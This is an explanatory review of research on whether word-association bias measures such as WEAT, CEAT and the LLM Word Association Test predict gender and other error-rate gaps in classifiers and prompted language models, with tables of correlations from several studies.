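Dataset balancing deletes sentences from the text before training. It removes some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to lower the bias, or sentences that go against one, such as "He was a talented housekeeper", to raise it. The researchers never removed more than 5% of the text.

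Attract-Repel changes the vectors after training. Its developers designed it to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to their original positions. To lower the bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues treated "she" and "analyst" as synonyms and "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms. To raise it, they did the reverse. A company that trains its own embeddings could use either method, but one that downloads them could use only Attract-Repel.

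They avoided hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves most words with the same neighbours, so they expected it to lower WEAT without affecting decisions. They built the word lists for both methods from the WEAT lists, adding each word's nearest neighbours until they had 200 to 400 words. The changes therefore targeted the associations that WEAT measures, which should have made a correlation easier to find.

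For each variant, they trained a new system on top of the vectors, which stayed fixed during training. There were three tasks:

- In English coreference resolution, the gap is the system's score on WinoBias sentences that fit a stereotype minus its score on sentences that go against one.
- In English hate-speech detection, the gap is the difference in recall (the TPR) or precision between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women.
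- In Spanish hate-speech detection, the researchers studied bias concerning women and, separately, bias concerning migrants.

For English hate speech, they subtracted women's scores from men's. The correlations below keep that order. Reversing it would flip the sign of each correlation.

### No correlation that holds throughout

No task showed a clear positive correlation between WEAT and error-rate gaps across every combination of embedding method and measure. WEAT would have to show this correlation in every combination, for every task, to be a usable substitute for error-rate gaps.

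The two measures came closest to rising and falling together in coreference. With word2vec, WEAT correlated moderately and positively with both the precision gap and the recall gap, but with fastText it did not correlate significantly with either. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggested that the difference arose because fastText combines a word's vector with those of its parts. "Childish" therefore shares a part with "child", and a change to one word affects many others.

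In English hate-speech detection, the combined data showed no relationship between WEAT and the recall gap. When the researchers separated the two methods of modification, the correlation was moderate and positive under Attract-Repel but moderate and negative under dataset balancing, so the two trends had cancelled out. This is worse for WEAT than a plain lack of correlation, because two sets of embeddings with the same score can lead to different gaps depending on how someone arrived at that score, which a firm that downloads embeddings usually doesn't know.

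Even the positive correlation does not mean that debiasing made the filters fairer. The unmodified filters already caught more of the hate speech aimed at women than at men, with a recall gap of 6 points. Under Attract-Repel, a lower WEAT score went with a wider gap in women's favour. The recall gap also varied little, even when WEAT scores differed greatly.

The precision gap did not correlate with WEAT under either method. It depended more on the choice of embeddings, since the unmodified fastText and word2vec filters had precision gaps in opposite directions.

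For gender in Spanish, the only correlation was a moderate negative one between WEAT and the precision gap, with fastText. The Spanish classifiers were better at finding hate speech against women than against other targets, so they showed no bias against women in the usual sense. For migrants, WEAT correlated positively only with the recall gap, with fastText and dataset balancing. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think this correlation is probably noise, because they had fewer data points in Spanish and struggled to produce an even spread of WEAT scores.

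They concluded that developers should not use WEAT to judge whether debiasing has worked. A developer could look for a combination of word lists, embeddings and task in which WEAT does predict the gap, but they noted that this search may take as much work as testing the application directly.

### Matching the words to the task

The main objection to this study is that its WEAT lists did not match the stereotypes in the tasks. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments in 2024 with lists matched to each task. For WinoBias, they used the dataset's own stereotypically male and female jobs and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her".

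For hate speech, they scored how strongly each word was linked to hateful tweets:

link = log₂(share of the word in hateful tweets / share of the word in all tweets)

A word scores 1 if it is twice as common in hateful tweets as in tweets overall. They scored words the same way for harmless tweets and for tweets about men and women, then chose eight words per list by hand. The hateful words included "evil", "idiot" and "stupid".

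The match is still loose. The eight harmless words included "thanks" but also "long", "national" and a dash, which are hardly opposites of hatred. Katô and Miyao also dropped three insults from the hateful words because they are aimed mainly at women. This keeps gender out of the list, but a filter may rely on those insults.

They produced 45 embeddings for each setting, more than twice as many as in each of the earlier experiments, by varying the strength of dataset balancing and Attract-Repel. They also added a second intrinsic measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), because it trains a small classifier and might therefore behave more like an extrinsic measure. RNSB works in three steps:

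1. Train a logistic regression on the vectors of the attribute words, for example to separate hateful words from harmless ones.
2. Apply it to words for each group and average the probabilities it gives.
3. Compare the averages.

The original RNSB measures how far the groups' shares of the total are from equal, without showing which group is worse off. Katô and Miyao had only two groups and used a version with a sign:

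RNSB = (f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ + f₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the average probabilities for the two groups of words. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, RNSB is 0.2, and if they are 0.6 and 0.4, it is −0.2. The sign matters in this experiment because some of the modified embeddings had the reverse of the usual stereotype.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the embeddings on the two measures instead of their exact values. The F1 score combines precision and recall. WinoBias has harder sentences, in which a system can resolve the pronoun only from the meaning, and easier ones, in which the grammar also helps.

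| Gap | Matched words, word2vec | Matched words, fastText | WEAT 6–8, word2vec | WEAT 6–8, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference F1, harder sentences | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.06 to 0.10 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| Coreference F1, easier sentences | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.14 to −0.09 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate-speech recall | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Hate-speech precision | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.08 to −0.03 | −0.25 to −0.19 |

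With matched words, WEAT predicted the coreference gap well, and the correlations for precision and recall were also between 0.84 and 0.91. FastText did as well as word2vec, so its use of word parts can't be the main reason for the earlier failure. The correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec almost disappeared with the original WEAT lists. RNSB correlated moderately with the coreference gap (0.56 to 0.67), but embeddings with similar RNSB scores had very different gaps.

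The two measures agree strongly only in coreference, which is not text classification. In hate-speech detection, the only text classification task in the experiment, matching the word lists to the task helped little. The strongest correlation was 0.33 (p = 0.021), but it was one of six for gender with matched words (three gaps for each of two embedding methods) and would not remain significant after correcting for six tests. With fastText, lists about maths and science, which contain no hateful words, did as well as the matched lists on the recall gap.

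The correlations at least have the signs Katô and Miyao expected. In their hate-speech test, a higher WEAT score means that male words are closer to hateful words. A filter that uses this association should flag more tweets about men, which would raise recall and lower precision for men. The correlations are indeed positive for recall and negative for precision. Their results on race also have the expected signs. This may be a weak real effect, though the recall and precision results come from the same models and so aren't separate evidence.

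Katô and Miyao tentatively explain the difference between the tasks. To resolve a pronoun, a coreference system links an attribute word such as "she" to one of the target words, which is close to what WEAT measures. In hate-speech detection, a tweet that contains a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech, since people also quote insults or use them about themselves, so the decision depends on the whole tweet, while WEAT covers only words. They say they could not establish the cause and that testing more tasks might be necessary.

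The contrast between the matched and the original lists may also be partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers changed both the lists used to test the embeddings and the lists used to modify them. With the matched lists, they moved job words towards or away from "he" and "she", so both WEAT and the coreference gap had reason to vary widely. With the original lists, they moved words about careers in general, maths and the arts, and the coreference gap may have changed too little for any measure to predict it. The experiment shows that changing an association can change the decisions that use it. It is weaker evidence that matched lists would correctly rank unmodified embeddings.

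The two measures can also be highly correlated without reaching zero together. WEAT and the WinoBias test are strongly correlated, but embeddings with a matched WEAT score of zero still had a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against replacing the WinoBias test with WEAT.

### Nineteen language models

Static embeddings are easy to modify, but by 2022 most new classifiers used contextual models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 such models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. For each model, they computed CEAT, the version of WEAT that draws on many real sentences. They then trained the model to classify comments from two datasets, Jigsaw Toxicity and HateXplain, and measured how much its FPR varied between groups.

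For gender, Cao and colleagues used only two groups, men and women, and summarised the differences in both FPR and CEAT as variances. The variance of two rates is proportional to the square of the gap between them, so FPR gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 count as the same. A positive correlation would therefore show only that models with larger differences on one measure have larger differences on the other, and one measure could be skewed against women while the other is skewed against men.

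Their original CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words. In a second version, they replaced these with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid" and "garbage", and 20 friendly ones, such as "thank" and "respect", from the Jigsaw comments.

| Extrinsic measure, for gender | Correlation with original CEAT | Correlation with toxic-word CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on Jigsaw Toxicity | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| FPR on HateXplain | −0.12 | 0.17 |
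| Toxicity of text the model writes | 0.21 | 0.91 |

Matching the words raised all three correlations, but the two for classifiers stayed close to zero. The correlation of 0.91 is for text generation, where the output comes directly from the model's own word probabilities, without a separately trained classifier layer. It is based on only 12 models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text, and one or two unusual models can strongly affect a correlation in such a small sample. For the sentiment of the generated text, the correlation went from −0.03 to −0.46 with the toxic words. That could mean the word lists no longer fitted the measure, or simply that such small samples give unstable results.

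In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) object to how all these studies define the gap. Cao et al. and Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. group texts by the people mentioned in them. Cabello et al. argue that researchers should group texts by author instead, because fairness is about how well a system works for its users.

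Cabello and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented town where southerners often use "northern" as a complaint and northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier learns that "northern" is negative. Removing this association does nothing for northerners, whose texts don't contain the word, and makes the classifier worse at classifying southerners' texts. The association would matter for fairness to northerners only if they used words for their own group more often than others do, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues find little support in the social sciences for the assumption that groups do this. Across widely used language models, they report no correlation between association measures and gaps between groups of users.

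The objection is reasonable for hate-speech filters, but gaps by target still matter there, because people targeted by abuse have an interest in its removal whether or not they write anything themselves. The objection matters less for occupation classifiers, because the person a CV describes is usually the one who submits it.

### The pretrained model or the training data

Correlations across models can't show where a classifier's gaps come from. Steed and colleagues investigated the source of the gaps by comparing occupations within one model, RoBERTa. For each of the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, they used the probabilities the pretrained model gave to sentences such as "She works as a nurse" to measure how strongly it linked the occupation to "she" rather than "he". They then trained the model on biographies without pronouns and divided women's true positive rate by men's for each occupation.

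The two measures had a correlation of 0.43. For toxicity, they compared how negatively the pretrained model completed sentences about 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", with the trained classifier's false positives for those terms. The correlation was 0.59. (Their printed formula is for toxic comments that the classifier misses, but their text describes false positives.) These correlations are higher than most of those above. They show that the occupations and terms with the strongest stereotypes tend to have the largest disparities in RoBERTa, but not that a model with stronger stereotypes overall will produce a less fair classifier.

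They also don't show that the stereotypes cause the disparities. A pretrained model learns from web text that most nurses are women, and a classifier can learn the same from the biographies. Steed and colleagues used regression to separate the two sources. For occupations, the pretrained model's stereotypes alone accounted for 3% of the variation in the TPR ratios. Adding women's share of each occupation in the training biographies raised this to 50%, and the estimated effect of the stereotypes changed from slightly positive to slightly negative.

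The 3% probably understates the role of stereotypes, because the regression treats each occupation's five sentence templates as separate observations, and single templates are noisy. The correlation across occupations is 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variance. The significance of the small negative effect is also doubtful, because the 140 observations come from only 28 occupations.

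In a second, more convincing experiment, Steed and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, without pretraining on web text. It was less accurate than the pretrained version (80.4% instead of 86.3%), but the two versions' disparities across occupations had a correlation of 0.93. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce nearly the same pattern.

The pretrained model plays a larger role in toxicity classification. Its negative associations accounted for 7% of the variation in false positives. Adding the share of toxic comments among those that mention each term raised this to 29%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The estimated effect of the associations hardly changed with this addition, so the training data does not account for it. The correlation between the disparities with and without pretraining was also lower, at 0.64. The 50 terms cover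 race, religion and sexuality as well as gender.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks with BERT and again found that the training data mattered more than the pretrained model's associations. Equalising the numbers of women and men in each occupation did not reduce the disparities in either study. Orgad and colleagues had more success with equalising, but their biographies still contained pronouns. Without pronouns, a classifier has to pick up gender from other words, and equalising the numbers doesn't change how women and men write.

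To find those other words, Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's vectors for words close to "he" or "she" that were common in the biographies. They deleted the top 75, and the disparity shrank in every occupation. Deleting words that scored highly along a gender direction in word2vec vectors had a similar effect. Researchers can thus use the geometry of embeddings to choose which words to remove, a more modest use than predicting a classifier's gaps, and then test the classifier's decisions to see whether removing them worked.

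### What a correlation over a few models can establish

The results of Cao and colleagues don't rule out a weak or moderate relationship, because a correlation from 19 models is imprecise. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for a measured correlation of −0.12 runs from −0.54 to 0.35. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study with 19 models would find a significant result only about one time in four, and a study would need about 85 models to find one four times out of five.

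But CEAT can replace a labelled test only if the two are strongly correlated. Even if the correlation were at its upper limit of 0.35, CEAT would account for only 12% of the variation in how much the FPR differs between women and men. For the HateXplain result with matched words, the upper limit is 0.58, which would account for about a third of the variation. These results don't show that the measures are unrelated, but they do show that CEAT was a poor substitute for a labelled test on these models and datasets.

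Modified embeddings give larger samples, but the 45 variants in each setting of Katô and Miyao's study all come from the same body of text, and many differ only in how strongly the researchers applied one of the two methods. The variants provide less independent information than 45 separately developed embeddings would, so the study's p-values are probably too small.

The size of a correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose each extra point of WEAT effect size adds 0.05 to a gap, and other factors make the gap vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the standard deviation of WEAT across the embeddings is 1, the correlation is 0.86. If it is 0.2, the correlation is only 0.32, although WEAT has the same effect on the gap. Katô and Miyao criticise the study of the 19 language models for this reason, since none of those models had undergone debiasing. Conversely, a high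 correlation across embeddings that researchers have altered to give extreme scores doesn't help a developer choose between two ordinary embeddings with similar scores.

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation further. If half of the variation in the measured gaps is random, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42. Small samples add to this noise, and Jourdan and colleagues found that common measures of gender bias were sometimes unreliable when the training and test samples were relatively small. The choice of test texts causes less error here than in an audit of a single classifier. If a test set contains unusually difficult tweets about women, the gaps of all the models shift in a similar way, which hardly affects their order. WEAT adds its own noise, because its effect size can change merely when the scores within a list become more or less spread out, as Schröder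 and colleagues show.

One score also cannot predict several gaps well unless the gaps correlate with each other. If a score has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two gaps, the correlation between the gaps must be at least 0.62. If the recall and precision gaps of hate-speech filters move in opposite directions, no association score can have a strong positive correlation with both. Measures of output disagree in newer models too. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten such tests on ten frontier models and found that the tests ranked the models differently.

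Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023) propose a way to test intrinsic measures without relying on noisy error-rate gaps in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* They simulate pretraining on texts with different, known amounts of bias and check whether each measure detects the difference. This can show whether a score correctly measures the bias in a language model, but a correct score could still predict a classifier's gaps poorly if the classifier learns most of its errors from other data.

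### Conditions that favour agreement

The measures are most likely to agree when a system's decision depends directly on the association being tested. Coreference is the clearest case, and Orgad and colleagues found their closest agreement there. A text classifier would come closest to this if its texts were short, contained the test's words and offered few other clues, but most real texts are different. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that a linear test can perfectly separate texts constructed to differ only in their group markers (AUC 1.0). On realistic texts, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The paper suggests that intrinsic measures correlate poorly with behaviour partly because testers use much stronger signals than a deployed system encounters.

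The two measures are also more likely to agree when the training data contains little information about the words in question, because the classifier then relies more on the embeddings. This may be why pretraining mattered more for identity terms, which are rare in the toxicity data, than for occupations, each of which has more than a thousand biographies. The association score is likely to be less informative for a developer with a large labelled dataset, but that developer is also better placed to measure the gaps directly.

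## Association tests and decision gaps in prompted language models

The classifiers discussed so far learned their task from labelled texts. Many developers now instead give a general language model an instruction, followed by the text, and use its answer as the decision. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, for example, each model received a biography and a list of 28 occupations, and could answer only with an occupation from the list.

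A prompted model has no separately trained classification layer, so its associations may affect its decisions more directly. Steed and colleagues found that RoBERTa learned most of its occupational bias from the biographies used to train it for the task, and a prompted model has no such training data. But developers also train chat models to avoid stereotyped answers, which may suppress an association in some kinds of answer but not in others. The wording of the prompt can also change the error-rate gap. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, a method called prefix prompting raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on biographies from 72.4% to 73.7% but widened its TPR gap from 6.1 to 7.3 percentage points. A company that uses a model over the internet usually can't inspect its vectors, so it can't run WEAT.

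### Asking the model to pair words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, proposed a substitute that needs only the model's answers. Their Word Association Test gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

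bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and positive values follow the stereotype. If Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Bai and colleagues calculate their example this way, but the formula they print divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35 for the same answer.

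In one reply, GPT-4 gave "boy" five of seven science subjects and "girl" five of seven humanities subjects, a score of 0.43. Unlike WEAT's effect size, this score does not depend on a standard deviation. It can still exaggerate bias, because the model has to choose one of two options for each word. A model that leans very slightly towards Ben for every office word and towards Julia for every wedding word may score 1, the same as a model with a strong stereotype.

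Bai and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias in 19. For gender, the models moderately associated men with science, careers and power. Yet GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests, where it answered 98% of one set of ambiguous questions with "not enough info". *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar contrast for seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

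The test uses the model's outputs, so it is not an intrinsic measure in the usual sense. Bai and colleagues compared it with a WEAT score from OpenAI's embedding models, because GPT-4's own vectors were not available. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) argues that the test may be indirect rather than implicit. The test doesn't ask for an opinion about a group, but a respondent could still answer it deliberately.

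That distinction matters for models that write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the test on 15 stereotypes with and without such reasoning.

| Model family | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
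| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The association of gender with career and family showed the second-largest drop of the 15. The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. But the Claude row compares one model with itself, so a single setting can turn a strong stereotype into a weak one. Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but tends to appear near bad things. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken associations in general, but it may help the model avoid an answer it has learned to treat as a stereotype.

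Bias in a model's written reasoning does not reliably predict bias in its answer either. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions about 11 kinds of bias, including gender. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6.

### Free associations and word probabilities

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, used collections of free associations instead of making the model choose between women and men. In these collections, people and three language models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku) had responded to each of about 12,000 cue words 100 times, giving three responses each time. Abramski et al. linked each cue to its responses to form a network, with stronger links for more frequent responses.

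Abramski and colleagues then put a quantity called activation on a word such as "woman" and let it spread. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. In a simplified example, "doctor" ends up with 0.3 when the activation starts at "man" and 0.2 when it starts at "woman". They compared activation in this way for five pairs of gender words and 50 stereotyped adjectives, such as "compassionate" and "forceful".

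All three models showed gender stereotypes, but the human network showed the strongest. Llama 3 had stronger stereotypes about men, while Mistral and Haiku had stronger ones about women. Exceptions included Haiku's closer link between "courageous" and "female". The experiment included no decisions, so it can't show whether a model with stronger stereotypes also has a larger gap in error rates between genders.

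If a tester can see a model's word probabilities, they can use those instead. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) give the model the beginning of a sentence, "These words are associated: man and", and record the probabilities it assigns to "math", "poetry" and the other attribute words. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and use them in the WEAT formula in place of cosines. The method reproduced all ten original WEAT associations in two versions of Mistral 7B and in GPT-2.

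Hodel and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' outputs. Across 399 words, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 with how pleasant one of the Mistral models rated each word. That correlation is strong, but most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, and asking a model how pleasant a word is comes close to asking for the association itself.

### Error rates when only the gender changes

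TPR and FPR gaps work for prompted models as they do for trained classifiers, provided the texts have correct labels. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) asked six models whether 8,243 fact-checked political statements were true or false. Each statement appeared with three versions of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". The positive class was "false", so the TPR is the share of false statements that a model called false, and the FPR is the share of true statements that it called false.

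The larger of the two gaps in absolute value ranged from 0.52 points for GPT-4.1 Mini to 2.81 points across the models. Gemma 3 and two Llama models labeled more statements false when the speaker was a man, while Phi-4 and Qwen 3 labeled slightly more false when the speaker was a woman. These gaps are much smaller than those of the older occupation classifiers, but the task is different, and changing a job title doesn't capture any other differences between women's and men's statements.

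A model can show a small gap between genders even when many of its answers change with gender. Llama 3.2 gave different verdicts for the male and female versions of 23.6% of the statements. It called about 12.9% of the statements false only when a man made them and 10.7% false only when a woman did, so most of the changes cancelled out and left a gap of 2.2 points. Some of the changes are probably random, since the models ran with their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers. Llama 3.2's verdicts changed about as often between the neutral title and either gendered title as between the two gendered titles, which is what random variation would produce.

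Keeping the wording fixed can also change the size of a gap. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examines language models as hate-speech classifiers. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When sentences differed only in the group they named, differences in false positives shrank towards zero, but differences in missed hate speech did not. These examples concern race and sexuality, not gender.

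Further training brings back the problem of unbalanced data. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a lower TPR for women than for men in most of the models it tested. The gap was especially large in a model trained further on the study's data, in which men sometimes outnumbered women by more than four to one. Adding summaries of case notes to the prompt tended to narrow the gap.

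### When a selection-rate gap is not a TPR gap

Hiring audits often have no correct labels, so they compare selection rates, the shares of "yes" answers. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal across groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared selection rates for 13 models that screened résumés. The paper subtracts women's rates from men's, so the signs below are reversed.

| Model | Selection-rate gap, in points (women minus men) |
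|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +5.80 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, was the only one of the 13 that significantly favoured men. The gaps for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were indistinguishable from zero.

A selection rate combines correct and incorrect acceptances. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

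selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

When p is the same for women and men, as it is when both names appear on identical résumés, the gaps combine in the same way:

selection-rate gap = p × TPR gap + (1 − p) × FPR gap

If everyone in the test is qualified, p is 1 and the selection-rate gap equals the TPR gap. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, if half of the applicants are qualified, a TPR gap of −0.10 and an FPR gap of +0.10 cancel, and the selection-rate gap is zero. The model still rejects qualified women at a higher rate than qualified men and accepts unqualified women at a higher rate than unqualified men.

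When the base rate p differs between groups, even a perfect classifier has a selection-rate gap, which is one objection to demographic parity. An audit with résumés that are identical except for the name avoids this problem and shows whether the name changes the decision, but it can't show whether the decisions were right.

### Evidence that associations carry over

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's occupational bias keeps its direction when the model is prompted to do a task. They used the WinoBias sentences about pronouns and jobs. In the intrinsic test, they looked at how the model continued the text. In the prompted tests, the model answered a multiple-choice question, either with no examples (zero-shot) or after three solved examples (few-shot).

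Their measure in every test is how often the model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" minus how often it did so when the pronoun was "she", calculated for each of 40 occupations. The correlation between the intrinsic and prompted values was at least 0.94 in all four models. The table gives the average size of the difference, in percentage points, for sentences whose grammar leaves the answer open and for sentences with only one correct answer.

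| Model and sentences | Intrinsic | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ambiguous | 46.0 | 48.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, one correct answer | 27.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, ambiguous | 38.4 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, one correct answer | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Falcon 40B, ambiguous | 39.7 | 45.4 | 38.8 |
| Falcon 40B, one correct answer | 19.2 | 11.0 | 15.4 |

The table omits the fourth model, Mistral 7B, because the paper prints the same zero-shot results for it as for Llama 3 8B, probably by mistake.

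The high correlations show that the same occupations lean towards the same gender before and after prompting, but they don't measure how strongly. When there was a correct answer, Llama 3 8B was 27.7 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and the zero-shot prompt reduced this gap by about three quarters, to 6.9 points. That reduction matters more than the correlation of 0.98 to someone who needs correct decisions.

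The prompt's wording could reverse the pattern. When Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt with invented claims such as "all flutists are men" and "all drummers are women", the correlation for Llama 3 8B became −0.62. The model's weights had not changed, so a WEAT on its stored word vectors would have given the same score as before. The same claims left Falcon's correlation at 0.87.

Bai and colleagues also found a link between associations and decisions. In their Relative Decision Test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a couple named Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to choose Ben for management. Across all the stereotypes, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score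 of 1.

This result probably overstates how well the test would predict decisions in practice. To calculate it, Bai and colleagues put both tasks in a single prompt, so GPT-4's word pairs were already in its context when it made the decision, and it may simply have matched the decision to them. They acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the association test. Neither workshop assignment was correct or incorrect, so the result measures stereotyped choices, not error rates.

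### Evidence that they do not

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied social class in Chile, where some surnames are typical of the elite. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status for a person with a given surname. The models then scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, while the evidence stayed the same.

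Seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than they did common ones. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 62.1 points, yet the scores it gave candidates with elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points. In five models, the effect on decisions fell within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations that Abdullah X had set in advance. The other three results were imprecise or close to the margin.

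The correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20 across the eight models. This is weak evidence, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 and most of the effects on decisions were too close to zero for any measure to predict. The individual results for Gemini and Claude are better evidence, and they show that a model can have a strong association but almost no effect on a decision.

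The association test also forced the models to answer. When they could instead say that a surname was not enough information, four of the eight did so every time.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* tests gender more directly, though all ten of its tests use model outputs. It applies them to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, with 268 test items about 40 occupations. Eight tests detected gender bias. In the other two, the questions about stereotypes were so explicit that the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

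The eight tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have little in common, was 0.07, no more than chance would produce. One reason is that the tests were unreliable, so the same test might have ranked the models differently with other questions. The models were also very similar, but the rankings still did not agree for six weaker models that differed more in ability, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

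The direction of the bias depended on the format. On a scale where positive scores favour men or follow the stereotype, the models scored +0.57 when they wrote descriptions of people and +0.27 when they resolved pronouns. When they chose between equally qualified job candidates, they scored −0.37, in favour of women. An auditor who saw only the descriptions would therefore predict the wrong direction of bias in hiring.

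Even so, the two tests may not be independent. Across the nine models with scores on both, the published figures give a correlation of 0.54 between pronoun resolution and hiring, so models with stronger stereotypes tended to favour women less. With so few models, this could easily be chance. The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused to choose a candidate. An audit should report refusals separately rather than count them as equal selection rates.

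### Models, attributes or measures

Comparisons within a single model give the clearest evidence that the measures matter. Llama 3 8B had a bias of 48.7 points on ambiguous sentences and 7.3 points on sentences with a correct answer, for the same occupations and with the same type of prompt. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time instead of making it choose between two. An association seems to have most influence when the model has to choose between groups and has little other information. The Chilean candidates came with detailed evidence, which may be why their surnames hardly mattered.

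The results also depend on the attribute tested. Using another set of questions, Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.98 between intrinsic and prompted bias for age, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, the models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, a much stronger preference than they showed for women. GPT-5.2 refused to choose between candidates by age but not by class or gender. The Chilean result is therefore weak evidence about how a gender association would affect decisions.

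Results also vary by model. On ambiguous sentences with a zero-shot prompt, Llama 3 70B showed about a third as much bias as Llama 3 8B, and reasoning lowered association scores for Claude but not for Gemini. The studies that found a link between association scores and decision gaps used different models, attributes and tasks from those that didn't, so comparing their main results can't show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

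None of these studies compares gender associations with TPR and FPR gaps on labelled texts in the same models. Chalehchaleh and colleagues measured the error rates but ran no association test. Bai and colleagues did run one, but the decisions they asked models to make had no correct answers, so error rates could not be calculated.
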